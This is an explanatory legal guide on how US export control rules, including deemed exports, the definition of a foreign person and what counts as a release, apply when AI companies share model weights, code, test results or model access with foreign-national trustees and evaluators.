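# Export Controls on Sharing AI Model Details with Foreign-National Overseers

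## What export law controls and why an overseer's nationality can matter

US export controls are federal rules on what people may send to other countries or disclose to those countries' citizens. They can affect the oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) companies because some overseers are not Americans. Suppose a company in San Francisco wants one of its trustees, a British citizen, to examine a model at its office before release. Even if she takes nothing home, the company's lawyers have to ask whether showing her the model is an export, because US law can treat a disclosure to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's own country.

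As of December 2026, no entry on the government's control list covers model weights as such (the numbers a model learns in training). A rule in force since November 19 removed the one that did, according to Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). Other technology on the list, such as certain unpublished encryption technology, remains controlled. The Commerce Department can also impose a license requirement on a single company by letter, so whether a company needs a license can change within hours, as it did in June 2026 for Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models.

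### What the regulations cover

The relevant rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR, 15 CFR parts 730 to 774), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) implements and enforces. They govern purely commercial items, some less sensitive military items, and "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. An item can be a physical good, software or "technology", which in the EAR roughly means information needed to develop, produce or use something.

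BIS draws its authority from the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which became law on August 13, 2018. One motive for the act, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls*, was to give the EAR a permanent statutory basis. The regulations had previously rested on a statute for national emergencies. ECRA gives the President power over exports, which he must exercise primarily through Commerce, as GAO, the audit office of Congress, noted in a 2026 decision.

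The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734* applies the EAR to every item in the United States, every US-origin item wherever it is, and some foreign-made items with enough controlled US content or a close enough link to US technology. It excludes published information, the results of fundamental research, the contents of patents, and any information that does not meet the definition of technology. A model that a company keeps secret is not published, so counsel should assume that an unreleased model in California is within scope. Other agencies control a few related subjects. For example, the State Department controls defense articles, and the Energy Department controls technology for producing special nuclear material.

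Even if the EAR apply to a model, a lawyer must still determine whether sharing its details requires a license. Part 734 warns readers not to confuse "subject to the EAR" with a license requirement, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Part 736* lets a person proceed without a license unless the regulations affirmatively require one. According to BIS, relatively few dual-use exports need a license.

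### Export, reexport and deemed export

An export in the ordinary sense is something sent abroad. The USPS guidance *532 Export Licenses* treats any item that goes from the United States to a foreign destination as an export, and its examples include clothing, circuit boards, blueprints and technical information. Both mailing a circuit board to a factory in Leeds and emailing the factory a blueprint are exports.

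A reexport is the shipment of an already exported item from one foreign country to another. If the Leeds factory ships the American board on to a customer in Brazil, US rules still apply to that shipment, and the factory may need a US license for it.

In a deemed export nothing crosses a border. An engineer in Ohio lays out controlled, unpublished drawings for a visiting engineer from Brazil, and the law treats the drawings as if they had gone to Brazil. Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports*, written for campus researchers, makes the same point: no equipment or paper has to leave the country. The definition in Part 734 is the releasing or other transfer of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. Each part of it matters:

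- A "release" is an inspection or exchange that actually reveals the technology or source code.
- A "foreign person", for an individual, is someone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a protected individual such as a refugee.
- Source code is the form of a program that people write and read. The definition expressly leaves out object code, the form that machines run.

A deemed export is treated as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For the British trustee, that is the United Kingdom, even if she never leaves San Francisco. If she reads the same US technology in the company's Paris office, that is a deemed reexport, also to the United Kingdom. BIS requires a license for a deemed export only if sending the same material to the person's home country would require one. The company may therefore need a license to show a document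 to a trustee who is a Chinese citizen but not to show the same document to the British trustee.

ECRA defines "export" to include the release or transfer of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, according to the text on GovInfo. This gives deemed exports a firmer legal basis than some commentary suggests. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a June 2026 Harvard Law Review blog essay, describes Congress as having apparently ratified them by acquiescence. A company that wants to contest an order will gain little by attacking the concept. It has a better argument over what counts as a release, which is the argument the essay mainly pursues.

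### Where a license requirement comes from

Part 736 lists five facts that determine a person's obligations: the item's classification, its destination, its end user, its end use, and certain conduct such as financing a weapons project. It then sets out ten general prohibitions based on those facts. An AI company deciding what to show an overseer can face a license requirement from four sources.

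1. **The control list.** The Commerce Control List gives each listed item an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), a short code that also points to the reasons for control. A separate Country Chart shows which destinations need a license for each reason. Both have to line up: a listed item needs no license under this prohibition if the chart has no requirement for that country. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list carry the label EAR99 and usually need no license. The entry that once covered model weights was ECCN 4E091.

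2. **The destination.** Embargoes can require a license for any item subject to the EAR, EAR99 items included. Rules short of an embargo can also single out countries, and the set changes. The November 2026 rule, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), added a license requirement for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exclusion for many US-headquartered buyers. (That rule writes "Super Intelligence", or SI, where earlier ones had "artificial intelligence", following Executive Order 14434.)

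3. **The end user or end use.** Part 744 of the EAR restricts exports to listed organizations and for listed purposes, among them nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons and military intelligence. An otherwise unremarkable disclosure can need a license because of who receives it. An outside evaluator whose employer is on the Entity List, the main roster of restricted organizations, raises this problem whatever her passport.

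4. **A notice to one company.** BIS can tell a single company that it now needs a license for specified exports, in what practitioners call an is-informed letter. ECRA contemplates this for emerging technology. In the text on GovInfo, it allows interim controls "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export". The opening section of Part 744, as BIS publishes it, refers to nine provisions under which such a notice can arrive, and an exporter whose transaction is already in transit at that moment must stop and get a license.

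According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, does not publish them, and often follows them with a broader public rule. The breadth of the June 2026 order was unprecedented. It covered every foreign person anywhere in the world, including those living in the United States, and it applied to two models that had been under no export restriction until then.

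The source of a license requirement also affects whether a company can use a License Exception, which allows some exports under the EAR without an application. Under Part 736, these exceptions apply to the prohibitions based on the control list and on foreign-made items and, in a few stated cases, to those covering embargoes and certain end users. They do not excuse a breach of an order. So a company that could otherwise rely on an exception to share listed technology with an overseer may be unable to do so once a letter names the company.

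### Who the overseers are and what they need to see

An overseer here is a trustee, non-executive director, advisory council member or outside evaluator who checks an AI company's conduct but is not its employee. Overseers differ in how much information they need. A trustee whose main power is to choose directors may be able to work from a written summary of test findings and the reasons for a release decision. A director who votes on the release may want the full test report and the record of incidents. An advisory council member with expertise in a field such as biological weapons may need the test questions and the model's answers, which can be more sensitive than anything else about the model. Outside evaluators usually need the most access, including long sessions with the model, sometimes with its safeguards removed, and occasionally details of its training or the weights. Hoefer (2026),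 in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, pointed out that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, already tests unreleased models under agreements with the major labs and has studied what models can do without their safeguards.

The legal risk rises unevenly along this range. A summary that contains no controlled technology raises no deemed-export problem, however alarming its conclusions. Someone who chats with a model sees its replies but not its weights, architecture or source code, and according to the Harvard Law Review essay, it would be "a considerable stretch" to call that a release. Access to the weights probably is a release, according to the same essay. But model answers can themselves contain controlled information, so counsel cannot clear a document just because it is a test result.

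### Why the rules fit overseers badly

The EAR developed around shipments. Where they deal with people, they are mostly designed for employees and visiting researchers. BIS has said that the deemed-export rule comes up most often in employment. Under its licensing guidelines, an application should include a résumé, a technology control plan (a document on how the company will limit the person's access) and, for a foreign employee, valid work authorization. A trustee who visits four times a year may not have work authorization.

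None of this exempts a British trustee from the deemed export rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* apply the rule to foreign nationals of every kind, including tourists, scholars, airline personnel and diplomats. The FAQs also state that the EAR do not regulate hiring. By the same logic, the EAR do not stop a company from appointing a British trustee, but they limit what the company may show her. A company could therefore lawfully fill a board with foreign members and only later find out that some of them are not allowed to read the board's papers.

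Some of the relief in the regulations is also limited to employees. When a company's foreign office shows US technology to someone from a third country, Part 734 excludes some of these disclosures from being deemed reexports. Two of the exclusions require the recipient to be a "permanent and regular employee" of the office. A trustee or an outside evaluator will have trouble meeting that description because she is meant to be independent of the company.

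The mismatch is also technical. Hoefer observes that export authorities assume discrete transfers of an identifiable item from one party to another, while a frontier model is a service that people can call at any time. The regulations address sending a file but are much less clear about a week of prompts. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts that BIS had long taken the view that no export occurred when a foreign user worked with software on a US server and could not download it or otherwise obtain code, a license key or controlled technology. The June order to Anthropic is hard to reconcile with that position.

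Licensing delays also matter more for an overseer than for an employee. If an employee's license takes months, the company can give him other work in the meantime, but an overseer who cannot see the material before a release decision will get it too late to inform that decision.

### The order of the questions

Counsel for the company in San Francisco can work through the problem in six steps.

1. **Who is the person?** Establish citizenship, permanent residency and protected status, and where the person will read the material.
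2. **What kind of access will they have?** Decide whether it would reveal technology or source code, or only let the person use the model or read conclusions about it.
3. **What is the material?** Classify the weights, code, technical documents and test findings separately, since one package may hold items with different answers.
4. **Is there a special order?** Find out whether BIS has sent the company a letter, and read its exact terms.
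5. **What authorization is available?** If the company needs one, look for a License Exception, apply for a license or ask BIS for a ruling.
6. **What arrangement will work?** Settle how the overseer can do the job within those limits, for instance with a redacted report or a session in which she uses the model but cannot copy anything.

Some cases end at the first step because there is no export. Under Part 734, giving technology or software to someone in the United States who is not a foreign person is not an export, so a US citizen on the same board can read everything there without an export license. For the British trustee, counsel should ask about special orders again on the morning of her visit, because the rules can change within a day. On June 12, Anthropic went from having no license requirement for its two models to shutting them off for every customer, because it could not reliably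 screen users by nationality.

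## Establish who counts as a foreign person and where the material will be read

Counsel need to know each overseer's citizenship or immigration status and where she will read the material. Either fact can make a disclosure an export, so even a disclosure to an American can be an export if she reads the material in Paris.

### Who is a foreign person

The EAR's glossary (15 CFR 772.1) counts every individual as a foreign person except US citizens, lawful permanent residents and protected individuals as defined in immigration law (8 U.S.C. 1324b(a)(3)). The EAR uses "foreign national" to mean the same thing.

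A company needs no deemed-export license to share controlled technology with a lawful permanent resident (a green-card holder), even if she has a foreign passport. The Bureau of Industry and Security confirms this in an archived set of questions and answers. Protected individuals include refugees and people with asylum. The Justice Department's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024), a fact sheet for employers, lists workers "granted" either status, so an applicant still waiting for an asylum decision is normally a foreign person. Someone on a work or student visa is normally a foreign person too, no matter how long they have lived in the country.

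The definition also covers organizations. A company, trust or other group is a foreign person if it is neither incorporated in the United States nor organized to do business there. International organizations, foreign governments and their agencies are also foreign persons. A testing institute that belongs to the British government is therefore a foreign person even if the evaluator it sends is American. A Delaware company with a foreign parent is not a foreign person, but each employee's status is separate from the company's, so showing technology to a French engineer on its staff can still be an export to France.

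A company will gain little by disputing the definition. Congress used much the same wording in ECRA (50 U.S.C. 4801, as reproduced on the customs reference site CustomsMobile). Commerce also relied on the EAR definition in its June 2026 letter to Anthropic, according to the Harvard Law Review essay.

### Which country the export goes to

For a foreign person in the United States, counsel must also identify the country of the deemed export. Section 734.13(b) of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines this as the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a Brazilian by birth became a Portuguese citizen in 2015, a deemed export to her goes to Portugal. If she then gained permanent residency in Japan in 2021, it goes to Japan, even though she is not a Japanese citizen.

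The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls this a "general policy" in its FAQs, and has departed from it at least once. In a February 2013 opinion, BIS treated as Canadian a group of regular employees who lived in Canada and had passed a Canadian security assessment. Some were citizens of third countries. Others were Canadian from birth but had later acquired a second citizenship, which would normally have determined their status. BIS explained that when a person's status is uncertain, it may consider their family, professional, financial and employment ties.

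A company should not apply that test itself to reach a more convenient country. The opinion interpreted an older regulation, which referred to a person's "home country or countries". The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted the present wording three years later, in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016). If the dates lead to one country but the person's life is plainly in another, the safe course is to ask BIS.

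The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department administers, are stricter than the EAR. They control defense articles and the technical data about them. Under the September 2026 text on Lexaris, a legal database, a release of technical data to a foreign person in the United States is an export to every country in which she "has held or holds citizenship or holds permanent residency". Even a citizenship she gave up decades ago counts. The law firm Wilson Sonsini gives the example of a Haitian who later became a Canadian citizen. She is Canadian under the EAR but both Canadian and Haitian under the ITAR. In 2022 the State Department proposed to disregard former citizenships, but the old wording remains in the 2026 text.

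The same people count as foreign persons under the EAR and the ITAR, but the EAR definition cites an outdated ITAR section, 22 CFR 120.16. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2022) reorganized that part, and the definition is now at section 120.63, as eCFR's *Foreign person* shows. Most of what an AI company shows an overseer will fall outside the ITAR, but if test results contain technical data about a weapon, the company needs the overseer's full citizenship history.

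### Where the material will be read

Location is a separate test from citizenship. Section 734.13(a)(1) defines an export as an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States, in any manner, regardless of who receives it. The exclusion that lets a US citizen on the board read everything applies only when she and the person giving her the material are both in the United States. If the company emails her a document while she is on holiday in Lisbon, it has exported the document to Portugal.

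The location test also covers more kinds of material, including object code, which the deemed-export rule leaves out. A company could give a compiled program to a foreign trustee in Boston without making an export, provided the program stays in the country, but sending the same file to an American in Lisbon would be an export.

When a foreign person reads a document abroad, two countries can matter. If the company sends a document to its Toronto office, and the office shows it to a visiting permanent resident of Singapore, sending it is an export to Canada and showing it is in principle a deemed reexport to Singapore. Two Americans in Toronto can pass the document between themselves without a further export, as long as no foreign person sees it.

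The Bureau of Industry and Security does not count sending unclassified technology or software as an export if it is end-to-end encrypted to stated standards and nobody intentionally stores it in certain restricted countries. This exclusion covers sending the file to Lisbon, but it is less clear whether the American there needs authorization to open it. One clause covers using a password to release technology "to yourself", yet the definition of release refers to disclosure to a foreign person, which she is not. A cautious company will treat her reading the file in Lisbon as an export to Portugal.

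### An invented trust with five members

Suppose an AI company in San Francisco answers to a trust with five members. The trust is organized in Delaware to do business in the United States, so it is not itself a foreign person. The company wants to give each member an unpublished document that contains technology subject to the EAR.

| Member | Status | Country of the export | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
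| A, a US citizen in New York | Not a foreign person | None | A and the company are both in the United States |
| B, a British citizen with a green card, in California | Not a foreign person | None | Her green card takes her outside the definition, and the document stays in the country |
| C, a Canadian citizen in Toronto | Foreign person | Canada | The company sends the document to Canada |
| D, a dual US and French citizen living in Paris | Not a foreign person | France | The company sends the document to France |
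| E, an Indian citizen who later gained permanent residency in Singapore, in the United States on a visa | Foreign person | Singapore | This is a deemed export, and her Singapore residency is more recent than her Indian citizenship |

The third column gives the destination to check for a license requirement, and there may be none.

A company is most likely to get B and D wrong, because a personnel file might list B as British and D as American. B can read the document in California as freely as A can in New York, but sending it to D is an export because she is in France. It would still be an export to France if she were only American and had rented a flat there for the summer, so her French citizenship is irrelevant. If D flew to San Francisco and read the document at the company's office, there would be no export.

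The order of events matters for E. If she had become an Indian citizen after living in Singapore as a permanent resident, the export would be to India. Singapore is not always the easier destination, as the November 2026 rule on advanced chips shows. If she has since given up her Singapore residency, the wording does not settle which country now counts, and the company should ask BIS. Under the ITAR, the company would have to consider both countries.

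All of these results apply in a group meeting. If the company presents the document on a video call with all five members in their usual places, it exports the technology to Canada, France and Singapore at once. An authorization for C does not cover E.

An order to a single company can also change the answers. Under the June letter to Anthropic, it would not have mattered whether E counted as Indian or Singaporean. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the letter also covered sending the models out of the United States, so D's American passport would not have settled her case in Paris.

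### How to ask about citizenship lawfully

The company must ask people about their citizenship to complete such a table, but US law limits how employers may use the answers. The Immigration and Nationality Act generally forbids employers from hiring, firing or recruiting on the basis of citizenship, immigration status or national origin. The Justice Department points out that the export rules do not regulate hiring, so an employer cannot cite them as a reason to advertise a job for US citizens only.

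The EAR define protected individuals by reference to the same section of the INA that prohibits this discrimination, so an employer gains little under the deemed-export rule by preferring citizens to green-card holders. If the company rejected B for a job because she is not a citizen, it would not avoid any license requirement in California and might violate the INA.

Covington's *Achieving Compliance in Hiring Under U.S. Export Control and Anti-Discrimination Laws* (2024) reports that the Justice Department has continued to investigate companies that discriminate because they misread the export rules. In April 2023, General Motors settled such a case for $365,000 in civil penalties. According to the National Law Review, the company also had to train its staff on the INA and stop requiring permanent residents to present foreign passports as a condition of employment. Hogan Lovells' *U.S.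 export controls compliance while avoiding immigration-related discrimination* (2023) notes that the department issued its fact sheet for employers at the same time.

The fact sheet does allow employers to ask. The Justice Department advises them to question only people whose positions require work with export-controlled items, and to explain that they are asking to find out whether the company needs an authorization. Employers should keep this check, and any copies of documents, separate from Form I-9, the federal form for confirming that a new employee may work in the United States. Workers may choose which acceptable documents to show for that form, and an employer who demands proof of citizenship at that stage denies them that choice.

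For the trust, a short questionnaire would do:

1. Are you a US citizen or national, a lawful permanent resident, a refugee or a person with asylum? (One "yes" covers the whole list, and the member need not say which applies.)
2. If not, where do you hold citizenship or permanent residency, and when did you obtain each?
3. Where will you read or discuss the material, including on trips?
4. Who else will see it or hear about it in the course of helping you?

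The form should go to all five members. A company that questions E but skips A because A sounds American risks a complaint of national-origin discrimination. The first question lists each status because "US person" is an unreliable shorthand. Boston College's *Key Definitions* warns that the term's meaning varies between sets of export rules and sometimes within one. The form should ask about former citizenships only if the material may fall under the ITAR.

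Avoiding the subject is no safer, because the Bureau of Industry and Security defines "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable, and it can infer that awareness from a person's willful avoidance of the facts. Having the answers on file before an order arrives also helps. The R Street Institute, a think tank, observed that the June order extended even to foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff, so a company under a similar order would need to know at once which trustees it could still brief.

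The INA's protection of trustees and advisors is less certain because its rules concern employment. Ogletree Deakins' *U.S. Department of Justice Issues Employer Guidance on Avoiding Discrimination* describes the fact sheet as covering decisions such as hiring, firing and recruitment. A trustee who receives no pay, sets her own hours and does not answer to the company's managers does not look like an employee, so the INA probably does not govern her appointment. An advisor on a monthly retainer who takes assignments from those managers is more likely to count as an employee, whatever title her contract gives her. An outside evaluator usually works for another employer. If the AI company asks that employer to send only US citizens, the employer takes on the INA risk when it recruits to meet the request.

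Other federal, state and local discrimination laws, which the fact sheet does not cover, may protect people whom the INA does not. For example, some federal courts have applied 42 U.S.C. 1981, which protects the right to make contracts, to private discrimination against noncitizens. Following the Justice Department's procedure for every overseer takes the company little effort and spares it from deciding who is an employee.

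### Birthplace, travel and helpers

Under the EAR, birthplace does not determine a person's country, though people sometimes rely on the birthplace shown in a passport. BIS's Inspector General once recommended using birthplace, out of concern that people from sensitive countries could get technology without scrutiny by holding citizenship or residency elsewhere. BIS rejected the idea, according to an article on Mondaq, and ended the rulemaking with its *Revisions and Clarification of Deemed Export Related Regulatory Requirements* (2006). A is a US citizen, so she can read the document in New York even if she was born in Tehran. A trustee born in Shanghai whose most recent citizenship is British counts as British.

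Birthplace matters more under the ITAR, but only as a clue to a citizenship the person holds or once held. The Directorate of Defense Trade Controls, the State Department office that runs the ITAR, said in an archived FAQ that a birthplace outside the person's present country would raise the question of dual nationality.

A member who can read a document without a license in the United States may need one to travel with it. B needs no license in California. If she flies to London with the document readable on her laptop, that is an export to the United Kingdom, even if she never opens the file, because the definition covers carrying an item out of the country as well as sending it. Her green card makes no difference because the issue is the destination. The company should clear each member for a particular place and have her check before each trip. Some license exceptions cover travelers,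 but someone has to confirm that one applies before she leaves.

Companies also forget that anyone who receives the material while helping an overseer needs the same analysis as she does. If A forwards the document to her assistant in New York, a Brazilian citizen on a student visa, that is a deemed export to Brazil, even though A could read it herself without an export. The same applies to an interpreter who only listens at a briefing, because an oral exchange can also be a release. If C emails the file from Toronto to a translator in Mexico City, that is a reexport to Mexico, whatever the translator's nationality.

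## Decide whether the overseer's access is an export at all

Once counsel know the overseer's status and location, they can ask whether her access to the material is an export. If it is not, the company generally needs no export license, even if the material is sensitive. For a foreign overseer in the United States, whether access is an export depends mainly on whether the company releases technology or source code to her. If she is abroad, it also depends on whether anything subject to the EAR crosses the border.

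### What counts as a release

Section 734.15 of the EAR describes two kinds of release. One is a visual or other inspection of an item that reveals technology or source code to a foreign person. The other is an oral or written exchange of technology or source code with a foreign person, in the United States or abroad.

Counsel can apply the definition in three steps:

1. Find out whether the overseer will see or hear any technology or source code. A trustee who learns only that a model failed a safety test receives neither.
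2. Check that the technology or source code is subject to the EAR. A company's unpublished training code is, but code that it has published generally is not.
3. Ask whether the inspection or exchange would actually reveal the technology or source code to her.

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised its definitions in 2016, it dropped older wording that covered visual inspection of US-origin equipment and facilities, because a person who sees a machine does not necessarily learn how to build it. "Merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and neither is "theoretical or potential access", because such access reveals nothing. The inspection does not have to be visual, since a person can also learn technology by hearing or touch.

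If the British trustee glimpses training code on an engineer's monitor while touring the San Francisco office, that is unlikely to be a release. If she sits beside the engineer for an hour and reads the code, the company has released it to her. If she has an account that could open the code but never uses the account, there is no release, though the company will want access logs to prove that.

These assurances come from BIS's published explanation of the rule, not the regulation itself. Some commenters asked BIS to specify in the text that an inspection must "actually" or "substantively" reveal technology, but BIS declined because it thought the intent was already clear. The word "reveals" supports its explanation, but "not necessarily" means that a brief look could still count. For example, an expert might learn more from an architecture diagram in ten seconds than a layperson would in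 an hour.

An export can also happen without a release. The deemed-export definition covers "releasing or otherwise transferring" technology or source code, and BIS kept the second phrase to show that a release is only one kind of transfer. A company that gives a foreign trustee an unencrypted drive of technical documents should therefore assume that it has made an export, even if she never opens them.

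### The exclusion of object code

The deemed-export rule doesn't cover object code, so a company can generally give a foreign overseer a compiled program as long as the program stays in the United States. But encryption software has its own definition of an export, in section 734.17, which covers both source code and object code and includes transfers inside the United States to "an embassy or affiliate of a foreign country." If a company's test package includes controlled encryption software, counsel should check this section before the company gives the package to a foreign government's testing institute, even at a meeting in California.

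### Encrypted files and passwords

Section 734.18 sets the conditions under which a company can send, carry or store unclassified, end-to-end encrypted material abroad without making an export. The encryption must meet a federal standard, FIPS 140-2 or its successors, or be at least as effective. Nobody may intentionally store the material in a Country Group D:5 country. These countries are under a US arms embargo and include China.

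"End-to-end" means the material stays encrypted from the sender to the intended recipient, and no third party gets the means to decrypt it. An organization may decrypt files inside its own security boundary, for example to scan for viruses. But BIS requires that boundary to lie within one country, so a company cannot include its San Francisco and London offices in the same security boundary.

Access to a file that meets these conditions is not a release while the file remains encrypted. A trust could therefore keep an encrypted copy of a model's weights with a foreign trustee, as a safeguard against loss or tampering, while the company kept the key. The exclusion would not let the trustee run the model, because it covers only sending, taking and storing.

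Giving the overseer a decryption key can itself require authorization. The EAR call decryption keys, passwords and network access codes "access information". Under section 734.19, if a company knows that handing over a password would lead to an unauthorized release, it needs the same authorization as it would to hand over the material. It therefore cannot avoid a license requirement by emailing an encrypted file and sending the password later.

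The overseer can be liable as well. Section 734.15(b) requires authorization for any act that causes a release "to yourself or another person", including the use of a password. BIS wrote this provision to make the hacker, not the owner of the hacked database, responsible for a theft, but the wording also fits a trustee who opens a folder with a password from the company. The provision has no knowledge requirement, so if the contents needed a license, she could be liable without knowing that they were controlled. Before opening a folder, she should ask the company to confirm in writing that she may.

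### Six kinds of access

The table covers cases where the overseer is a foreign person in San Francisco, the material is unpublished and the company has received no special order. A "yes" means only that the company has to check whether it needs a license.

| Access | Is it an export? | How firm is the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the weights | Probably yes | Disputed in the United States because weights may resemble object code; firm if the copy goes abroad |
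| A session with read access to weights or activations | Yes, if it reveals the weights in a usable form | Disputed for small samples and for activations |
| Source code on a screen | Yes | Firm, except for a brief glimpse |
| Prompting the model through an interface | Probably no | Well supported by the text and past practice, but Commerce took the opposite position in June 2026 |
| Watching a demonstration | No | Firm, unless the presenter explains how the model works |
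| Reading a report | Only if it contains technology or source code | Firm for plain conclusions, disputed for some technical detail |

If the company sends a copy of the weights to London, that is an export, whatever legal category the weights fall into. If it gives the copy to the British trustee in San Francisco, the deemed-export rule applies only if the weights count as technology or source code.

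Most commentary treats model weights as technology. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls them the "cleanest fit" for export control because they are "the actual technology item itself". BIS seems to have agreed in January 2025, when it listed some weights under ECCN 4E091, where the "E" designates technology. It has since repealed that entry.

The definition of technology fits weights less neatly than this suggests. It covers information necessary for developing, producing or using an item, so a lawyer has to name the item. If the item is the model, the argument is nearly circular, because the weights are most of the model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the word "models" in the definition does not refer to AI and has been there since at least 1996.

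The argument that weights are source code is weak. People write source code and can read it, while weights are numbers produced by training that nobody can read as instructions. Weights are more like object code, since a machine uses them and a person cannot understand them by looking at them. But object code consists of instructions, whereas weights are data that a separate program uses.

If a court accepted the comparison with object code, giving the trustee the weights in San Francisco would not be a deemed export. A company should not rely on this argument, because it cannot recall the weights once someone has copied them. It should treat the weights as technology and check whether sharing them requires a license.

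**A session with read access.** Outside evaluators who study a model's internal workings may want to read its weights on the company's server, or its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input. If an evaluator can run a script that reads out every weight, the session is hard to distinguish from giving her a copy. But if she looks at only a few hundred weights out of billions, she learns almost nothing about how to build or run the model, and BIS's explanation of "reveals" supports the view that there is no release.

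Activations are harder to assess because a user who records enough of them can sometimes calculate the weights. In a simple layer, the model multiplies a list of input numbers *x* by a table of weights *W* to get an output *y* = *Wx*. If *x* has 5,000 entries, then 5,000 independent inputs and their outputs are enough, in principle, to solve for *W* exactly. On BIS's reasoning, being able to do this calculation is not a release, but doing it might well be. A company can reduce the risk by letting the evaluator run agreed analyses and see summaries without downloading the raw activations.

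**Source code on a screen.** This is the clearest case of a release among the six. Unlike a machine, where a viewer has to infer the underlying technology, source code is itself the controlled material, so displaying it to an evaluator who reads it reveals that material even if the evaluator cannot download the file. A company can argue that a page that scrolled past in two seconds was not released, but it cannot argue that about code the evaluator reviewed.

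An overseer who prompts the model receives only its answers, so this access is probably not an export of the model under the definition of release, although Commerce's action against Anthropic in June puts that in doubt. The answers can themselves contain controlled technology, which counsel must assess separately.

**Watching a demonstration.** A trustee who watches an employee use the model has even less access than one who prompts it herself, so the risk lies in what employees tell her. If she asks why the model performs so well on a task and an engineer describes an unpublished training method, the company may have released technology through an oral exchange. The company should brief the presenter on which questions to defer.

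**Reading a report.** A report is a written exchange, so whether sharing it is an export depends on its contents. Test scores, descriptions of incidents and a recommendation to delay a release usually fall outside the definition of technology, and information outside that definition is generally not subject to the EAR. The company can then send the report to London as freely as it can show it in San Francisco. An appendix with training settings or a description of the architecture is more likely to be technology, but the company can often send the report without the appendix.

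### The case that prompting is not an export

The dispute over prompting matters especially to evaluators, because many of them work mostly by prompting models. It also affects overseers who live abroad. When a trustee in London prompts a model in California, text crosses the border in both directions but the model stays in California.

In a January 2009 advisory opinion, BIS said that providing computing capacity through grid or cloud services is not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this position in a 2014 opinion, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Mayer Brown cites a 2011 opinion to similar effect. It reports that companies have relied widely on all three, and that the opinions were still on BIS's website at the end of June 2026, after Commerce had sent its letter to Anthropic.

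The 2016 rule supports the same conclusion. In response to two commenters, BIS said that the EAR do not control services as such, with two exceptions. These are certain help by US persons with missiles or with chemical or biological weapons, and servicing an item in connection with a violation. Answering a trustee's prompts on the company's own server would normally fall under neither exception.

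Commerce can make two arguments against relying on the opinions. First, the opinions are interpretations, which an agency can revise. Second, they dealt with ordinary software and computing power. Using a hosted accounting program does not give someone the means to build a rival program, but heavy use of a language model might.

The opinions on hosted software also had conditions, including that the foreign user receive no software license key. That condition could cause trouble because section 734.19 broadly describes license keys as keys that let people use software, and gives them the same classification as the software they unlock. Commerce could argue that a login or an API key (a code that lets a customer's program send prompts to a model) is a license key. The better reading is probably that it isn't, because the overseer never has the software to unlock, but the regulation does not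 address hosted services directly.

The Harvard Law Review essay's second argument against treating prompting as an export is an analogy to object code. A skilled programmer can reconstruct source code from object code, though the work is slow and difficult. The EAR nonetheless exclude object code from deemed exports. By the same reasoning, the essay argues, prompting a model should not count as a deemed export just because someone could use it to copy the model's abilities.

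The object code exclusion applies only inside the United States, so it does little for the trustee in London. It is also an express exception, and a government lawyer could say that BIS would have written one for AI models if it had wanted one. Even so, the comparison with object code favors the company, because someone who prompts a model gets only its answers, not the whole program that a recipient of object code gets.

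### What Congress's unfinished bill suggests

The Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683) would extend ECRA to remote access. An official summary, reproduced in CongressDocket's *Remote Access Security Act*, defines remote access to include a foreign person's access over a network to an item under US jurisdiction. The bill would let BIS require licenses for such access to controlled items, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026).

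The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* still lists it in the Senate Banking Committee, which also has a companion bill, S. 3519, introduced in December 2025. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless Congress enacts one first.

Mayer Brown infers from the House bill that BIS would need additional authority to regulate remote access. Rozenshtein also attributes the House vote to the fact that export controls have not traditionally covered foreign users of hosted American software. Even after the June letter, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a Cloud Security Act on June 26, saying that current controls did not adequately address remote access to advanced chips, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI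 loophole* (2026).

This evidence is useful but limited, because one chamber's vote does not change a 2018 statute, and legislators sometimes pass bills to confirm a power an agency may already have. The Cloud Security Act also concerns rented chips, not models. BIS's conduct is stronger evidence. In October 2023, BIS expressed concern that China could rent computing power it could not buy, and wrote that it was still considering a regulatory response. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* (2025) reads this as an acknowledgment that the chip rules did not cover such rentals.

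BIS responded in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, its most ambitious rule on AI. Under the rule, BIS presumed that certain rentals of computing power would lead to an unauthorized export of controlled AI models. BIS thus tied the control to the transfer of an item and did not declare remote access to be an export.

### The position Commerce took in June 2026

In its June letter to Anthropic, Commerce required a license before any foreign person could access two models, including through an API. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce took two novel steps by treating a model itself as the controlled item, where earlier controls had dealt with weights or source code, and by treating remote access to the model as a release.

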